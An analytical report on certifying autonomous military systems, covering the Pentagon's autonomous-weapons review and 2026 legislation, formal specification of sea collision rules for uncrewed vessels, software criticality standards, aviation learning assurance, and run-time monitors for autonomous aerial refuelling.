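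The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any one of the four reviewing officials may request a waiver, whereas the 2012 wording implied that all the approving officials had to ask together. Scharre calls the waiver an escape clause from the whole approval process. The waiver does not cover the testing requirements, which are in a different part of the directive. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

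The directive also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes representatives of the reviewing officials, the department's lawyers, its AI office and its operational testers. The group tells programmes whether they need the review, helps them prepare for it and supports the senior officials, but it does not make the decision.

Nobody outside the department can tell how strictly the officials apply these criteria. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. When campaigners against autonomous weapons asked in January 2023 about past use of the process, the department answered that it could not comment on specific weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that a later law requires annual reports to Congress until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

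### Approval without a pass mark

The senior review is a policy decision, whereas a NAVAIR flight clearance rests on engineers' findings. The officials judge whether the department should develop or field the weapon for a particular purpose, and they rely on others for the technical evidence.

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to undergo "rigorous" checks of its hardware and software and "realistic" developmental and operational tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which means looking for things the system does that nobody designed or expected. After initial operational testing, engineers must test any change to make sure it has not weakened a critical safety feature. If the software gains a new operating state, testers must characterise how the system behaves in it. This requirement suits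 software with a known list of modes, but it may be harder to apply to a neural network, because retraining can change what the network recognises without adding any mode that an engineer could list.

The directive does not specify how to run these tests or what result is good enough. Together with training and doctrine, the tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated, stay within its limits and be robust enough to minimise failures. Scharre points out that the 2012 version used "ensure", which was a stronger requirement. The glossary defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission.

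If the patrol vessel's weapon picks the wrong target in two of 1,000 simulated attacks, the directive provides no way to decide whether it passes. It doesn't specify how closely the simulation must match conditions at sea, how many more runs the testers need, or whether two errors would be acceptable if both involved fishing boats. It does make the research under secretary responsible for overseeing work on new test methods and on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which suggests that such thresholds were considered necessary but left for later.

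Supporters of the revision value it mainly for making the procedure clearer. According to Scharre, the old directive described a review without making clear how to start one or whom to ask. Programmes now have an office to write to, a flow chart, a working group and a list of criteria. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the rewrite seemed meant to let project managers go ahead, because they would know which requirements they had to satisfy. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, saw the same clarity as a problem, arguing that the directive makes it easier to develop autonomous weapons and is "not a policy of self-restraint".

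The supporters are right that a programme manager can now follow the review from beginning to end. That helps much less with the technical question of what evidence would justify confidence in a machine's choices. Three officials can confirm that a test plan exists and that a report has arrived, but the directive leaves testers to decide what that evidence should be. Nobody has yet written a standard of proof for them to use, so a certifying official cannot borrow one from the weapons review.

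### The 2026 bill and later changes

On 8 June 2026, US Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The bill would write much of the directive's review into law and extend it to some AI capabilities that are not weapons. The research under secretary would carry out both reviews, consulting the Vice Chairman before fielding. The first review would come earlier than under the directive, before prototyping as well as formal development. Each verification would be valid for three years, and weapons that had passed or been exempt under the directive would eventually need verification under the bill. The only waiver in the bill applies to the updated legal review.

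The bill would also bring the law closer to requiring a human on the loop. Personnel would have to monitor deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons consistently, and operators would keep a means of switching them off. The Secretary of Defense could make an exception for a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if, after a review, the Secretary found it safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives with continuous supervision. The Secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, any of which could block the exception by objecting within 30 days.

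This is a comparative test, which the directive lacks, and it resembles the British principle of equivalence. Someone would still have to measure both systems in the same conditions, and the bill does not explain how. However, the bill would have the working group issue safety standards and would make the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's budget request that year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. Unarmed platforms and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels would remain exempt.

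The Senate Armed Services Committee put language that largely matched the bill into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act, adding a repository for data on failures and near misses. The House committee's version would instead have directed the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, eight days after the Senate failed to get enough votes to take up its own.

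Negotiators then combined the two, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the resulting text on 8 December. Its announcement did not mention the weapons review or list which provisions the text kept, and the text still had to become law. The negotiated bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its table of contents includes a section on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels". Judging by its title, that section concerns the vessels themselves, armed or not. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the January 2023 version of the directive as the most recent.

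## Turning the collision rules at sea into a specification that can be checked

An official can inspect a written statement of what a machine must do in each situation, but not the machine's judgment. Collision avoidance is a promising duty to start with, because captains already follow written rules for it, the COLREGs, and the US Navy examines its officers on them. It also matters for safety, since *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which COLREG violations were the largest contributing factor.

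Costello and Xu wrote a formal specification for one part of this duty, avoiding a single other vessel in the open ocean. A formal specification describes the required behaviour precisely enough for someone to look for gaps and contradictions before programmers write the software. Costello and Xu worked out the requirements, wrote and analysed the specification, turned it into a protocol for programmers and tried the protocol on cases. They offer the product of each step as certification evidence.

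The vessel in the study follows a planned track, far from land and shallow water, with no human in or on the loop. The COLREGs set the limits of its clearance envelope, the conditions within which it may behave autonomously. When it must avoid another ship, its software may choose how far to turn and how to return to the track, weighing fuel and time, as long as the manoeuvre meets the specification. The official needs good reason to believe that no manoeuvre will fall outside the envelope, but doesn't have to predict each one.

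### Requirements from the rules and from officers

To learn how the Navy applies the COLREGs, Costello and Xu drew on observations aboard a Navy ship during a seven-month deployment and interviewed senior surface warfare officers.

When two ships risk colliding, the rules usually require one of them, the give-way vessel, to take early and substantial action to keep clear. The other, the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed, which lets the give-way vessel predict where it will be. If two power-driven ships meet head-on, both must turn to starboard (right).

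The COLREGs set no distance at which a risk of collision begins, so Costello and Xu used the 3-2-1 rule, a rule of thumb that cautious commanding officers use. The software predicts how close the other vessel, called the contact, will come if both ships hold their course and speed. If the contact will stay at least 3 nautical miles off the bow, 2 off the beam (the side) and 1 off the stern, it poses no threat and the USV carries on.

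If the contact will come closer, the software works out who must give way. It first checks whether either ship is overtaking the other, which means approaching from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam. An overtaking ship gives way. Otherwise the software compares the types of vessel, and the lower-ranked one gives way. The ranking runs from vessels "not under command", which cannot manoeuvre as the rules require, down through fishing and sailing vessels to power-driven ships and seaplanes. Between vessels of the same rank, the decision depends on their relative positions. In a crossing, the ship that has the other on her starboard side gives way and should avoid passing ahead. The overtaking check comes first because a sailing boat that overtakes a motor ship must keep clear, even though she would otherwise have priority.

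Navy officers remember the stand-on vessel's duties as "shall-may-shall". The vessel shall hold its course and speed at first, may manoeuvre if the give-way vessel has not done enough by the time the ships reach a danger range, and shall manoeuvre once the other ship enters a critical range. Costello and Xu set the "may" range at a nominal 5 miles and tied the critical range to the 3-2-1 distances, leaving engineers to adjust the numbers for each vessel.

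A fixed range of 5 miles gives two ships about 18 minutes if they are closing at 17 knots, but less than eight at 40 knots. In *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* (2025), Heistand and Payne let the equivalent range vary with the vessels involved. Both are engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and the Navy funded their work. They also define "in extremis" in a way that a computer can apply during an encounter. The ships are in extremis once no course and speed open to the autonomous vessel would avoid a collision if the other ship kept its own course and speed.

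### One encounter, state by state

Costello and Xu wrote their requirements as a state machine, which lists the states the software can be in and the events that move it between them. The machine has 12 states, lettered A to L.

Suppose a USV is steaming north at 12 knots. A contact 10 miles to the north-east, on bearing 045, is steaming west at the same speed. Both vessels are power-driven, and visibility is good.

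| State | What the software does | Result in this encounter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Detects the contact | 10 miles away, bearing 045 |
| B | Applies the 3-2-1 rule | Closest approach is zero, after about 35 minutes |
| D | Checks for overtaking | Neither ship is overtaking |
| E | Compares types of vessel | Same rank |
| H | Checks the geometry | The contact is to starboard, so the USV gives way |
| F | Manoeuvres | The USV turns 60 degrees to starboard |
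| G | Monitors the contact | Closest approach is now about 5 miles, after about 22 minutes |
| L | Treats the contact as no longer a factor | The USV returns to its track |

The contact starts 7.07 miles north and 7.07 miles east of the USV. At 12 knots each ship needs about 35 minutes to cover 7.07 miles, so they would reach the same point at the same time. After the turn, the contact moves west at 22.4 knots and south at 6 knots relative to the USV, a combined 23.2 knots. The closest approach is then 7.07 × (22.4 − 6) ÷ 23.2, or about 5 miles. The contact passes down the USV's port side and is closest when slightly forward of the beam.

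Other manoeuvres would give less room. A 30-degree turn at the same moment would increase the closest approach to only 2.6 miles, with the contact 60 degrees off the port bow. That meets the 2-mile limit for the beam but not the 3-mile limit for the bow, so whether the turn complies depends on the exact bearing at which the bow zone ends. If the USV waited until the ships were 5 miles apart, about 18 minutes later, a 60-degree turn would increase the closest approach to 2.5 miles.

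### Checking the specification

Costello and Xu next set out the vessel's tasks in a table with 11 variables, such as whether the contact is the stand-on vessel. Each variable has the value yes, no or not applicable. They used the table to check that the specification was consistent, meaning no situation calls for two different actions, and judged that it was because no two tasks had the same set of values. They also judged it complete, meaning every situation calls for some action, because the table listed every possible combination of values.

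They then broke the requirements into 11 propositions, such as "USV is give-way vessel due to hierarchy", and drew a flow chart with an assessment for each one. A programmer can write code from the flow chart. An official can trace a decision in it back to a requirement and see what the software should never do, such as turn for a contact that will pass at a safe distance.

The list of transitions between states still has at least two gaps. Once the software has determined that a contact will pass safely, it moves to state C and monitors the contact. It can leave state C only if the contact passes and draws away. If the contact instead turns towards the USV, an assessment in the flow chart should detect the turn, but the state machine has no transition from C to a state in which the USV would act.

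The other gap appears if the worked encounter is reversed, so that the contact approaches from port and must give way. The USV holds its course in state I. The description of state J allows the USV to manoeuvre at 5 miles if the contact has not done enough. But the listed event that moves the software from I to J is a manoeuvre by the contact. If a programmer followed the list literally, the USV would keep holding its course when the contact did nothing.

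Both gaps would be easy to repair, and a reader can find them by hand before anyone builds a boat. That is a good argument for this kind of evidence, because nobody could find a similar omission by reading the weights of a neural network. The gaps also show that the completeness check was weaker than its name suggests. It covered combinations of the variables that Costello and Xu had chosen, but did not establish that the state machine could respond to every sequence of events.

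Costello and Xu say that their analysis is not formal verification, which would need more explicit definitions and would have to cover all possible situations, including different environmental conditions. A common next step is model checking, in which a program explores the states a system can reach and looks for violations of a stated property. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, surveyed 181 papers and found that 130 used model checking, while only six relied on formal specification alone. They also warn of a possible gap between what formal verification delivers and what regulators expect.

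### Ten exam questions and a fatal collision

The Navy's surface warfare school gave Costello and Xu ten questions of the kind it uses to examine officers on the COLREGs. In one, a power-driven vessel sights a sailing vessel off her port bow, and the candidate must identify the stand-on vessel. Costello and Xu worked through the protocol by hand and reached the correct answer on all ten, provided their assumptions held.

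The result shows that Costello and Xu had transcribed these parts of the rules faithfully. But exam candidates are told that the other vessel is under sail, whereas a USV would have to work that out from the other vessel's lights and shapes. No software ran, and they accept that the answers alone would not qualify a vessel to deploy without a human in or on the loop.

They also worked through a real accident on paper. On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, heading south at 22.1 knots, collided off Japan with the container ship ACX Crystal, heading east-northeast at 18.5 knots. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, seven sailors died and the destroyer sustained more than $300 million in damage. The Fitzgerald was the give-way vessel, and the NTSB determined that the probable cause was its bridge team's failure to take early and substantial action.

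In the replay, the software detects the Crystal at 12 miles, predicts a violation of the 3-2-1 rule, determines that it must give way, turns and monitors the result. Costello and Xu conclude that the ships would have passed safely. They add that at 5 miles the software would have been in state K, where it "shall" manoeuvre, although elsewhere they give 5 miles as the distance at which it "may" manoeuvre. This inconsistency doesn't affect the conclusion, since a give-way vessel should have turned long before reaching that distance.

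The accident shows the value of a wide margin. According to Defense News' *Fitzgerald Revisited* (2020), the NTSB found that a turn from 190 to 200 degrees, eight minutes before impact, put the destroyer on a collision course. Without the turn, she would have passed about half a mile ahead of the Crystal. That distance is far inside the 3-2-1 limits, so the protocol would have treated the Crystal as a threat even before the ships were on a collision course.

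But other ships were near the Crystal. Japan's transport safety board, the JTSB, found that the destroyer's crew were watching another container ship, on a parallel course to the north of the Crystal, and did not keep a proper lookout for the Crystal. The NTSB's reconstruction, described in gCaptain's *NTSB Issues Safety Recommendations in USS Fitzgerald Collision Investigation*, includes two other merchant ships, the Maersk Evora and the Wan Hai 266. The replay leaves out this traffic and assumes that the software has accurate information about its surroundings, which the bridge team apparently lacked. It therefore supports only the claim that the software would have identified the need to turn if it had tracked the Crystal correctly and no other ships had been nearby.

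Some later work relaxes the assumption of perfect tracking. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) calculate all the positions and headings that the other vessel might reach, given disturbances such as waves. Their software reports the best and worst cases for each condition in a rule instead of a single answer. They tested it in simulation and on small physical vessels in waves, but only for head-on and crossing encounters between two vessels. A monitor of this kind could also help enforce limits while a vessel is operating.

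### When a third ship arrives

Researchers can now handle two-vessel encounters fairly routinely in controlled conditions. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters with no collisions or rule violations. A third ship creates a different kind of problem because the COLREGs assign duties between pairs of vessels. A ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and, at the same time, turn for one crossing from starboard.

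Much of the recent work uses temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) writes the give-way rules in this notation. If an encounter persists for a set time, the vessel must make the required turn within a time limit and remove the collision risk within twice that limit. A computer can check a recorded or simulated voyage against rules written this way.

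Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, used a version of temporal logic that also measures how close a ship comes to breaking a rule. Scores run from −1 to 1, and anything below zero is a violation. The researchers, from the classification society DNV, simulated a ship meeting one vessel head-on while another crossed from port. The ship had to turn to starboard for the first vessel and hold its course for the second. Neither of the other vessels manoeuvred.

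A simple turn to starboard scored −1.0 on the stand-on rule and −0.02 on the rule that covers avoiding immediate danger. When the ship instead made a full circle before turning to starboard, every score was positive, although the lowest was only 0.01. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the size and shape of the safety zones around the ships, so a small change to a zone could presumably turn that pass into a failure. The circle also scored a perfect 1.0 on the stand-on rule. The formula allows a stand-on vessel to manoeuvre once the other ship is close enough, but a navigator on another ship might be surprised that a full circle counts as perfect compliance.

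*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) ranks avoiding a collision above the give-way and stand-on duties, as the COLREGs do. It leaves those two duties unranked against each other because the COLREGs don't specify which takes priority. The software then searches for an equilibrium, a set of paths in which no ship could do better, judged by its own priorities, by changing only its own path.

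None of the seven simulated encounters, which involved two to four vessels each, ended in a collision. In one, three ships approached in a triangle, so that each had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turned to starboard, breaking their stand-on duties. The software classed these violations as "forced" because any available path that kept a ship's stand-on duty would have meant doing worse on a duty of equal or higher priority. It could explain every violation in the seven encounters this way.

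This is useful evidence for certification because an official who learns that a vessel broke a rule can see which other duty made that unavoidable. Lercher and colleagues also proved that ranking a ship's own aims below its legal duties can remove acceptable outcomes but can't create new ones. In the triangle, doing this cut the number of equilibria from 102 to 17, all of them lawful. A navy could therefore add its own preferences about time or distance without redoing the legal analysis.

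The method still requires a lot of cooperation from other ships. Every vessel chose from a limited list of paths and committed to one before the encounter began. In the versions meant for practical use, the vessels also exchange proposals until they agree. An ordinary merchant ship with an officer on the bridge does none of this, and a warship may not want to broadcast its intentions.

### Rules that call for seamanship

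Some rules are hard to translate even when only two ships are involved. Pedersen and colleagues list "safe speed", "ample time", "readily apparent" and "safe distance" as terms with no agreed numerical values. According to *Declarative ship arenas under favourable conditions*, the distance at which navigators choose to act is mostly subjective and reflects things such as their experience at sea. A specification has to replace these differing judgments with a number, and logic can't show that the number is right.

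Specialists also disagree about what the rules mean. In an earlier version, Krasowski and Althoff gave the stand-on duty the lowest priority because a vessel's role can change when the other ship alters course. Pedersen and colleagues object that this may breach Rule 13, under which a vessel still counts as overtaking until she is past and clear. A model checker would not catch this kind of error, because the software could follow the mistaken rule perfectly, so someone who knows both the law and seamanship has to review the translation.

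Heistand and Payne grade manoeuvres rather than just passing or failing them. The grade is a weighted average of scores for things such as the size of a turn, the number of course changes and the time lost. Minimum range has triple weight, and the distance when crossing another ship's bow has double weight. A first turn of 30 degrees gets full marks for being apparent to the other ship, though they note that case law suggests 35 degrees.

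In one simulated crossing, the vessel wavered and scored 0.74. In another, it made a single clear turn and scored 0.99. These scores probably match a mariner's judgement of the two manoeuvres. But the vessel came inside the test's 2-mile limit both times, at 1.89 and 1.97 miles, so a vessel can break a limit and still get a high average score. Heistand and Payne designed the scores to compare versions of the software and set no pass mark.

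Many mariners don't want numbers in the rules. Hannaford and Van Hassel, who studied the views of licensed deck officers, concluded that the COLREGs should not be quantified. The officers' objection is reasonable, because a captain must be able to treat a crowded strait differently from an empty ocean. A navy could leave the COLREGs unchanged and put its numbers in the certificate for a particular vessel, much as captains already put ranges in their standing orders.

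Rule 2 is the hardest to specify. It calls for the precautions required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", and allows a "departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". *MASS COLREG and Technologies* reports that developers in simulator trials found it very hard to turn such phrases into algorithms. *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues* (2024) describes as contentious whether the good-seamanship rule even applies directly to autonomous ships. *Resolving Legal Ambiguities* (2025) partly addresses the problem with a tree of rules in which specific rules take precedence over general ones. The software resolves conflicts between rules, records its reasoning and selects one manoeuvre. This makes its choices easier to review, but it can resolve only the kinds of conflict that someone foresaw and put in the tree.

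Heistand and Payne suggest comparing the software's seamanship with that of people. They would first adjust their scoring until it matched the grades given by Navy instructors, then score a large number of certified ship handlers in the Navy's training simulators and run the autonomous software through the same scenarios. An official could then see where the software fell within the range of human performance. This would begin to supply the benchmark that "as good as a qualified pilot" and its British equivalent lack. The current scoring, however, leaves out Rule 2, encounters with several vessels and manoeuvres in extremis.

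## Limiting behaviour that cannot be fully verified

A certifying official needs evidence that software does what its specification requires. For ordinary software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and test that code. This method does not work for a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples. Aviation engineers have therefore controlled how the network learns and surrounded it with simpler software that can overrule it. Using the simpler software is the more direct route to a certificate because an official can verify it with existing methods. This approach works best when the machine always has a safe fallback.

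### How much checking the software needs

A software fault is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it arrive, so engineers can't measure how often software fails the way they measure how quickly a bearing wears out. When analysts work out how an accident could happen, they typically set the probability of a software failure at 1, according to a briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association. Safety standards therefore base the level of rigor for analysing and testing software on the harm a failure could do.

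The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, also takes account of how much control the software has. Engineers grade the severity of a hazard and place the software in one of five control categories, which Smith (2012) set out in a briefing on the standard. Severity and category together give a "software criticality index", where 1 is the most demanding.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
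|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act, or displays a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a separate controller must complete, or supplies critical information, with independent back-ups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
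| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. They can leave out the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3.

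Suppose a ship's software helps to avoid collisions that could kill people, which makes the hazard catastrophic. If the software only adds to what the officer of the watch can already see, it is in category 4 and has an index of 3. If it orders turns that the officer must confirm, and independent back-ups exist, the index is 2. If it turns the ship by itself and nothing can intervene, the index is 1. The code may be nearly the same in all three cases, but the third requires two more layers of analysis than the first because the officer has been removed.

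This standard calls software "autonomous" if nothing can intervene to stop it, whether or not it exercises judgment, so even a simple timer that fires a rocket motor can qualify. Category 2 allows the intervention to come from an independent safety mechanism instead of a person, so an automatic monitor can replace some of the protection that the officer gave. The monitor would move the software from index 1 to index 2 for a critical hazard, but for a catastrophic one the index would stay at 1 and the developers would still have to analyse the code.

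DO-178C, the civil guidance for aircraft software, bases its levels only on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures respectively, and level E covers failures with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

DO-178C does not separately grade how much control software has, so removing the pilot raises the software level only if it makes a failure more harmful. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The network is at level D because it only advises a pilot, who makes the decision. If it changed the altitude by itself, a wrong answer could do more harm and the level would probably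 rise.

### Why the usual checks fit a neural network badly

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* points out that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design. For example, if an aircraft must not retract its wheels while standing on them, an engineer can find the lines of code that prevent this and test them with the aircraft on the ground and in the air. Engineers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If some code never runs during testing, they have either missed a requirement or found code that shouldn't be there.

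For a neural network, engineers can still write the top-level requirement, such as "locate the centre of the fuel coupling to within 4 inches", but they can't break it down further. The network consists of numerical weights set during training, and no particular weight corresponds to a particular requirement. Test coverage is also uninformative. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce 100 per cent coverage. That test would reveal almost nothing about how the network handles the next image.

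Mathematical proof can verify some of a neural network's behaviour. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used a tool called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for avoiding mid-air collisions. But the computation required grew exponentially with the size of the network, which limits such proofs to small networks or small regions of the possible inputs.

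### Assuring the learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to examine the process that produced the network, an approach it calls learning assurance. Its 2021 guidance, quoted by Aviation Today (2021), would shift assurance to the correctness and completeness of the data and to "the learning and its verification". The developer must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements and works on data that was not used to train it.

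Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other side through increasingly complete tests. EASA's version is a W because it adds a second V for machine learning. For a network that finds a refuelling hose in camera images, the work would go roughly as follows.

The developers first define the conditions of use, such as tanker type, light, cloud and distance. They collect images that cover those conditions, check the labels and divide the images into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. After training the network, they freeze it and measure its accuracy on the test images and its sensitivity to small changes in them. They then transfer it to the aircraft's computer and show that it performs no worse there, because a network trained on powerful machines may behave slightly differently on the smaller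 processors used in flight. Finally, they test the whole system against the original requirements. Throughout, they keep records that link each version of the network to the data and settings that produced it.

This process makes some errors much easier to find. If the network misses the hose at dusk, an engineer can check whether the training set contained enough dusk images. The process is less helpful for predicting errors. EASA asks developers for measurable limits on how much worse the network will perform on new data. But Christensen and colleagues note that EASA acknowledges the theoretical limits are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. EASA also leaves the choice of methods open. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found no regulatory guidance on which tools developers should use to meet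 EASA's objectives.

The FAA would put more weight on the finished product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants developers to set requirements for properties of the trained network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to changes in the input, and then show that the installed system meets them. This seems right, since careful record-keeping can't show that a network works. But a good test score means little if the test images don't resemble what the aircraft will encounter, so an official also needs evidence about the data.

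Both regulators are starting with networks that stop learning before they enter service. EASA will not initially accept machine learning in software or hardware at levels A or B, the two most critical. Its guidance has concentrated on systems that assist people or work under their oversight. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue that would extend the guidance to "advanced automation", including operations without the human user present. Comments closed in August. In September, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that the proposal would support future rulemaking, so developers do not yet have a rule to comply with.

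### A draft standard for less critical functions

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main product is a draft standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in EUROCAE's numbering), for developing aircraft and air traffic systems that use machine learning. The draft uses the same idea of learning assurance as EASA. It adds a layer for machine learning between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware, without changing any of them.

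*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the scope of the standard's first issue. That issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. The highest assurance level it allows is C, so developers can't use it for systems whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. It also leaves out information security and human factors. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, had not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

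Even this limited standard has taken longer than planned. An earlier version of the EUROCAE working group's page gave a publication target of 31 December 2025. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee moved the target to June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. By late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave the target as 31 December 2026, with supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), due in mid-2027.

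A military developer may be able to use the standard for a network that schedules maintenance or advises a pilot. But if a network steers an uncrewed aircraft towards a crewed tanker, a collision would be catastrophic, so the developer would have to design the aircraft to prevent an error by the network from causing one.

### A monitor that can overrule the network

Run-time assurance is a way to do this. A simple monitor watches the complex function while the system is operating and overrides it when its output would leave safe limits. ASTM International published a standard practice for uncrewed aircraft, F3269, in 2017. Costello and Adams describe an arrangement with four parts:

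- The input monitor checks the data before the complex function uses it. It might reject a reading that is outside the expected range or has changed faster than is physically possible.
- The complex function, such as a neural network, works out an answer.
- The output monitor compares that answer with limits that engineers set in advance.
- The switch sends an acceptable answer on to the vehicle's controls. If the answer is unacceptable, it flags an error or substitutes a predetermined safe command.

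Because the monitors and the switch are deterministic, engineers can check them under *MIL-STD-882E* or DO-178C. These components normally have to meet a high standard because the vehicle's safety depends on them, but a program that compares a position with a boundary is far easier to analyse than a neural network.

Costello and Xu explain in *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation* that NAVAIR's current process requires testing a system under all possible conditions to find out what it will do, which they consider unaffordable for an autonomous system. With run-time assurance, the official instead has to establish what the system will not do.

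However, a monitor does not automatically lower the standard for the network. The index for a catastrophic hazard remains 1 in *MIL-STD-882E*, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA gives no reduction just because a network is part of a larger system. The developer must still persuade the authority that the monitor would catch the errors that matter.

### Refuelling from a tanker

In June 2021 Costello and Adams's colleagues in naval aviation tried the idea at a two-day online summit of engineers from the Navy, Air Force, Army, NASA, the FAA, universities and manufacturers including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. They worked on a hypothetical aircraft so that competing companies could speak openly. The aircraft had to take fuel from a tanker in flight, with nobody in or on the loop.

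The US Navy's tankers trail a hose with a coupling at the end, surrounded by a basket called a drogue. The receiving aircraft has a probe, and its pilot must guide the tip into the coupling to within 4 inches. The drogue moves in turbulence and in the air pushed ahead of the approaching aircraft, so satellite navigation alone can't guide the probe. The summit's aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to find the drogue.

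Uncrewed aircraft had already refuelled in demonstrations, but with a person in or on the loop and under interim clearances. The summit looked for a way to obtain a permanent clearance. Its procedure lets the network control only the last few feet.

| Phase | What the aircraft does | How it finds its position |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Flies to the pre-contact position, 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue | Differential GPS, relative to the tanker |
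| Handover | Looks for the drogue and changes its guidance to follow it | From GPS to the camera and neural network |
| Contact | Steers the probe into the coupling and records the contact point relative to the tanker | Camera and neural network, relative to the drogue |
| Fuel transfer | Pushes the drogue forward about 10 feet, which starts the fuel, and holds position | Differential GPS |
| Withdrawal | Brings the drogue back to the contact point, returns to pre-contact and continues its mission | Differential GPS |

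Differential GPS is satellite navigation with corrections that make it much more precise. The monitor uses it to enforce a three-dimensional keep-out zone around the tanker in every phase. The monitor also enforces a "corridor of autonomy" behind the tanker, which is the network's clearance envelope. If the aircraft is about to leave this corridor, the monitor returns it to deterministic control.

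Costello and Xu later proposed dimensions for the corridor behind an F/A-18 tanker. They put the drogue's normal position 5 feet below and 42 feet behind the refuelling pod. The corridor is a cylinder with a radius of 5 feet that extends 10 feet forward and 10 feet back from the best refuelling point. The receiving aircraft ignores anything outside the corridor that looks like a drogue, such as the tanker's exhaust nozzles.

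These dimensions need more work. The corridor is supposed to contain both the drogue's normal position and the fuel transfer position about 10 feet further forward, with some room for movement. If the corridor is centred on either position, the other lies at its end, with no room for movement beyond it. A reviewer can find this problem with simple arithmetic, which is an advantage of putting the limits in a monitor.

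Within the corridor, Costello and Xu add a "cone of happiness" that narrows towards the 8-inch mouth of the coupling. The cone allows the probe to be well out of line at 10 feet but only very slightly at 5 inches, much as a human pilot accepts a smaller error at close range. If the probe's tip leaves the cone, the aircraft slows down, drops back to the pre-contact position and can try again. Flight tests would have to determine the size of the cone.

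The cone's weakness is that its position depends on the network's estimate of where the drogue is. If the network places the drogue a foot to the left of its true position, the estimate is still inside the corridor, and the probe could follow the misplaced cone perfectly and miss the coupling. The corridor's radius is 15 times the error allowed at contact, so it can catch large errors, such as mistaking an exhaust nozzle for the drogue, but not small ones. The monitor protects the tanker, but the network still has to be accurate enough to complete the coupling without damaging the drogue or the probe.

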